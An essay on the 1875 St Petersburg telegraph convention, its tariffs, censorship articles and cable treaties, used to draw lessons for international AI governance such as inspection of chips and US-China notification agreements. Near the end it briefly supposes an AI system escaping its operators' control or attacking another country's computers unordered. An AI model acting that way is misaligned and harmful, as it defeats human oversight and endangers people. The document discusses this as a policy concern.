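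That conference met for seven weeks. It cut the convention to 21 articles of principle and moved everything likely to change, including the tariffs, into regulations that telegraph officials would revise at later meetings. The Austro-German union had made a similar division in 1857. *Conférence de St-Pétersbourg* (1927), an article in the Union's journal, explains that the conference split the rules this way to make joining easier, especially for the big companies, and to avoid calling a diplomatic conference for every improvement. The treaty was still in force, unchanged, when the journal article appeared 52 years later.

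Separating the convention from the regulations had drawbacks. According to the 1927 article, essential rules were treated the same as minor details, and parts of the convention plainly contradicted the regulations. Article 16 of ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Saint-Pétersbourg* required every member government to approve a conference's revisions, although Richardson writes that the regulations did not need the signatories' approval before taking effect. Each telegraph administration had one vote at a conference, and any government could block the result afterwards. The system was faster because the negotiators were engineers and managers who met every few years and had the same practical problems.

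The delegates disagreed about Sunday hours and transit charges. The Spectator reported in August 1875 that the British delegates objected to handling ordinary telegrams all day on Sundays, and won the right for any country to shorten its Sunday hours if it gave notice through the bureau. Germany wanted transit charges to follow distance, at 20 to 30 centimes for every hundred kilometres. Austria-Hungary wanted one transit price between two countries, whatever the route, with the income going into a common fund. Both plans would have reduced the income of states that benefited from the existing charges, and the conference sent both to the bureau for study.

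### Articles 7 and 8

Two articles of the 1875 convention let governments depart from their other commitments under it. Article 7 let a state stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 8 let it suspend the whole service, or certain lines or kinds of message, for as long as it liked, provided it told the other governments at once.

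Article 7 had grown weaker with each revision. In 1865 a government that stopped a telegram had to tell the sender immediately. The version agreed in Rome required it to tell only the telegraph administration of the country where the message began. The British Post Office used Alfred Brasher's translation of this version, *The International Telegraph Convention* (1872). The 1875 treaty left the procedure for stopping telegrams to the regulations and did not require governments to notify anyone, though telling senders would have been a small burden.

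Neither article set a test that another state could apply. The government that stopped a telegram decided whether it was dangerous, and in 1865 the sender could appeal only to that government's telegraph headquarters. No court or arbitrator could hear a complaint from another member. The warring states that censored cables in 1914 were using powers the convention had always left them.

### Sharing the price of a telegram to India

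The 1875 tariff set a single price for telegrams between most of Europe and India, whichever European country the sender was in. Customers paid by the word, and the price depended on whether the message went through Turkey or Russia. For places in India west of Chittagong, the states shared it like this, in francs per word:

| | Through Turkey | Through Russia |
|---|---|---|
| European states | 0.825 | 0.525 |
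| Turkey | 1.525 | – |
| Russia | – | 1.705 |
| Persia | – | 1.07 |
| Persian Gulf cables | 2.10 | 1.65 |
| India | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Total | 5.00 | 5.50 |

For a ten-word telegram sent from Paris through Germany, Austria-Hungary and Turkey, the clerk collected 50 francs. France, Germany and Austria-Hungary were each entitled to 22.5 centimes a word. The conference set that rate by taking the old European charge of 3 francs for twenty words, raising it by half because even a very short telegram took some handling, and dividing by twenty.

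France therefore kept 2.25 francs and credited Germany with the remaining 47.75. Germany kept 2.25 and credited Austria-Hungary with 45.50, and Austria-Hungary kept 2.25 and passed on 43.25. Turkey's share was 15.25, the Gulf cables' 21 and India's 5.50. The remaining 1.50 francs, left over because three states had used less than the whole European allowance, went to the administrations outside Europe. Neighbours settled only the balance between them, so the Paris office never had to send money to Bombay.

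British India ran the Gulf cables as well as the Indian lines, so it received 26.50 of the 50 francs. Its delegates had accepted 0.55 francs a word for the Indian lines, though they were entitled to 0.65, because the higher rate would have made the Turkish route cost 5.10 francs a word, an awkward sum to collect in countries that used the franc.

The table also shows why states kept to the tariff. Turkey earned 1.525 francs on every word sent across its territory between Europe and India, but senders could use the Russian route instead. If Turkey had overcharged or delayed messages for days, it would have lost traffic to Russia.

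### Britain, the United States and the cable companies

Britain stayed away in 1865 because private companies owned its telegraph, and it joined after buying them out. Müller, in *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population*, writes that the Union made state ownership or total control of the land lines a condition of membership. The 1865 convention had no such condition and let any state join on request. But a government that did not run its country's telegraph would have found it hard to promise special lines and uniform rates, and that difficulty probably had the same effect as a formal condition.

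Britain's delegate in 1875 lacked the authority to sign, so Britain joined through a separate document that also covered Gibraltar and India. The voting rules favoured empires, because a government with more than one telegraph administration could ask for a vote for each, provided each sent its own delegation.

The United States sent its chargé d'affaires in St Petersburg to the 1875 conference but did not become a member until 1932. It could stay out because American telegrams reached Europe over private cables, whose owners had their own agreements with the European networks. But as a non-member, it had no vote on the rules that applied to those telegrams once they came ashore.

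Eleven private companies also came to St Petersburg, according to *Conférence télégraphique internationale de St-Pétersbourg* (1875) in the Union's journal. James Anderson, a spokesman for the Eastern group of companies, represented three of them. The companies could advise but not vote. The Union's main way to put pressure on companies was in the 1865 text, which excluded the offices of any company that refused its rules from the international tariff. A company that owned an ocean cable had little to fear from this, because the states needed its cable as much as the company needed the states.

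The Union therefore never controlled the price of sending a message across an ocean. Müller writes that by the 1880s four groups of companies had divided the world's long-distance cables among themselves, and that their rates were exempt. A message from Britain to New York cost at least £20 in 1866. By 1888 the price had fallen to a shilling a word, but one word still cost twice as much as a whole twelve-word telegram inside Britain. Within Europe, where states owned the wires, the Berlin conference of 1885 clearly cut prices. Schipper credits the German postmaster Heinrich von Stephan, whose proposal the conference adapted.

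John Henniker Heaton, a British member of Parliament, believed that cheap rates would raise international traffic from 25 million to 300 million telegrams a year. The companies thought that few people would want to send social messages overseas at any profitable price. Heaton campaigned for more than twenty years and lost, so neither forecast was properly tested.

### Protecting cables, except in war

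The Telegraph Union's convention did little to protect seabed cables, which fishing boats and anchors kept breaking. At a separate conference in Paris in March 1884, 27 countries signed a treaty to protect them. The United States had refused to join the Telegraph Union, but it signed this treaty, which did not require it to own any cables.

The treaty made it an offence to break a cable deliberately or through serious carelessness. Ships had to keep a mile away from a vessel laying or repairing one. A fisherman who cut away his net to save a cable could claim the net's value from the cable's owner, so he had less reason to cut the cable instead. Each country punished its own ships, but a warship of any member could ask to see the papers of a captain suspected of breaking the treaty. An American naval crew did this in 1959 when it boarded the Soviet trawler *Novorossiisk* after several Atlantic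 cables broke off Newfoundland.

Under Article 15, none of this limited the freedom of countries at war. Britain therefore did not break the 1884 treaty when one of its ships cut Germany's Channel cables in 1914. Without this exception the treaty would probably have failed, since the naval powers expected to cut cables in wartime and would not have given that up. The treaty they did sign dealt with accidents, which happened every year and were a more common danger than war.

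### Which promises held

The telegraph agreements worked best where a state that broke them hurt itself straight away. If Belgium had used a different alphabet, its operators could not have read incoming messages. If it had withheld a neighbour's share of the charges, the neighbour could have done the same to it the following month. Uniform rates, common equipment and quarterly accounts therefore needed no other enforcement.

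The convention's most ambitious limit on governments was that a state that banned private codes at home still had to carry coded messages across its territory, unless it suspended the service. In peacetime this rule greatly helped merchants, but it reduced the state's control over what passed through. The rule depended on each government wanting its own messages carried in return. In 1914 Britain wanted to stop Germany's messages more than it wanted its own carried through Germany, and Article 8 allowed it to suspend service. The convention kept officials from casually obstructing the telegraph but did not bind a government that thought its survival was at stake.

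### The problem an AI treaty would solve

For the Union's 160th anniversary, eTrade for all (2025) described it as a product of pragmatism instead of idealism and suggested that its history offers some perspective on AI. It is encouraging that states that distrusted one another built a lasting institution and that engineers kept its rules up to date. The history gives less reason to expect that states will want to cooperate on AI. A French telegram could not reach Vienna unless other states carried it, whereas a French company can use an AI model without any other government's help, as long as the supplier is willing to sell.

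Testing is the closest thing in AI to the Strasbourg table. A developer that wants to sell one model in several countries may have to satisfy the American security agencies, the European Commission and other regulators, each with its own tests and deadlines. The telegraph unions were good at solving this kind of problem. If governments accepted one another's test results, developers would save time and regulators would see more evidence.

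The network of government AI safety institutes is the body most likely to do it. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China, launched it in November 2024, and some have tested models together to compare methods. Like the meetings of telegraph directors, it brings together specialists, who work on shared measurements. But it has no treaty, no common budget and no rule requiring members to share what they learn with each other. It also depends on companies and their home governments giving foreign institutes access to the models, and the Trump administration has not published its rules on this.

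### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to report on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue in which all governments could discuss AI. The panel's closest precedent is the Berne bureau, which also gathered information for everyone and had no power to give orders.

The 1865 convention obliged every member to send the others its traffic statistics, a map of its network and notice of any line that failed, without being asked. This gave the bureau an advantage that the UN panel lacks, since AI companies have no such duty to the panel. The most useful evidence about frontier models is inside a few companies, which have already shown that they will withhold what they think would help rivals, as Anthropic did with METR. The panel can summarise published research very well and still lack evidence about the most important models.

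In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. The American government could reasonably think it had little to learn from a report on its own companies. Smaller countries have more to gain from the report, because few of them can afford to test frontier models, and a summary by scientists whom no company pays is better than a company's marketing material.

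### Inspection on nuclear lines

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA inspection. In return the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, so joining brings a benefit, as it did in the Telegraph Union.

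Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material because it is physical and they can weigh it. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so it knows roughly how small a loss it has to detect. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and inspectors could count them in a data centre. It would be harder to establish what the chips are doing, because the same machines train new models and answer customers' questions, and from outside the building both uses show up only as heavy electricity use. Inspectors would need access to the operator's records, or chips that kept a tamper-proof log of their own work. States would also have to lower any computing threshold regularly as algorithms improve, which is an argument for copying the St Petersburg split between a lasting treaty and adjustable regulations.

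The nuclear bargain is also a poor precedent for AI because it mainly restrains countries that do not have the weapon, while the five recognised nuclear powers submit only what they choose to inspection. In AI, the countries that most need watching are the leaders, the United States and China. A better precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors live beside their factories. They agreed because each feared the other's missiles more than it valued its own. American and Chinese leaders would have to see the most advanced AI in the same way, and both still treat it mainly as something to win.

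### The Intelsat model

Some researchers have proposed a joint AI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Eleven countries signed its founding agreements in August 1964. The United States started with a 61 percent share, held through a private company that Congress had created. Other members bought smaller shares and could use the satellites. By 1969 the network covered the world. Later rules tied each member's share to how much it used the system.

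Intelsat let countries join through private companies, which avoided the problem that had kept Britain out of the Telegraph Union in 1865. It also suited a technology that one country clearly led. The United States kept control and gained partners who paid part of the cost and had less reason to build a rival. The partners got a small vote and a service they could not have afforded alone.

For AI, the partners would probably be American allies, including those whose companies make chips and chip-making equipment. They would most want a guarantee of supply. The American export order of June 2026 cut allied governments and companies off from Anthropic's newest models as abruptly as anyone else. A share in a joint project could come with a rule that the majority owner may not cut members off without notice and a vote. Without that rule, members would be paying for a service that the majority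 owner could suspend, as Article 8 allowed governments to suspend telegraph service.

Two differences between satellites and AI weaken Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. A satellite could earn money for years, but an AI project would have to raise money for a new model every few months, and a member that hesitated would delay the rest. Satellites also only relayed calls, whereas a leading AI model could give its majority owner military and economic power over the minority, so partners would need a say in its use as well as its price. The Soviet Union never joined the early Intelsat and set up its own system, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. China would have as little reason to buy a minority share in an American AI project.

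### What the United States and China could agree

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a sensible first promise because neither side gave up anything it wanted, but neither got a way to check that the other was keeping it.

An agreement to notify each other would be the next easiest. Article 8 required a government to tell the others immediately when it suspended telegraph service, and members kept one another informed of broken lines. The two governments could promise to warn each other when an AI system escapes its operators' control, or attacks computers in the other's country without anyone having ordered it. Neither would have to reveal how its models work. Both would benefit, because a government that sees an unexplained attack on its power grid may assume the other ordered it. The Washington–Moscow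 hotline of 1963, which began as a teleprinter link over a transatlantic cable, served the same purpose.

Limits on development would be much harder, because the two governments want different things. China wants advanced chips, and Washington could offer them in exchange for inspection of the data centres that house them. Access to chips is the nearest AI equivalent to the telegraph's reward of connection, and it would appeal to many other countries too. But the House committees that reported on Chinese models in November want tighter controls. Also, a telegraph network could disconnect a member that cheated, whereas chips, once delivered, keep working after a country expels inspectors.

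The United States would also need a reason to accept inspectors itself. It already has the chips and the leading companies, so membership would give it no new technology, only confidence that China was also holding back. That confidence would matter a lot to a government that expects the next few generations of models to be dangerous, but very little to one that expects to win the race safely.
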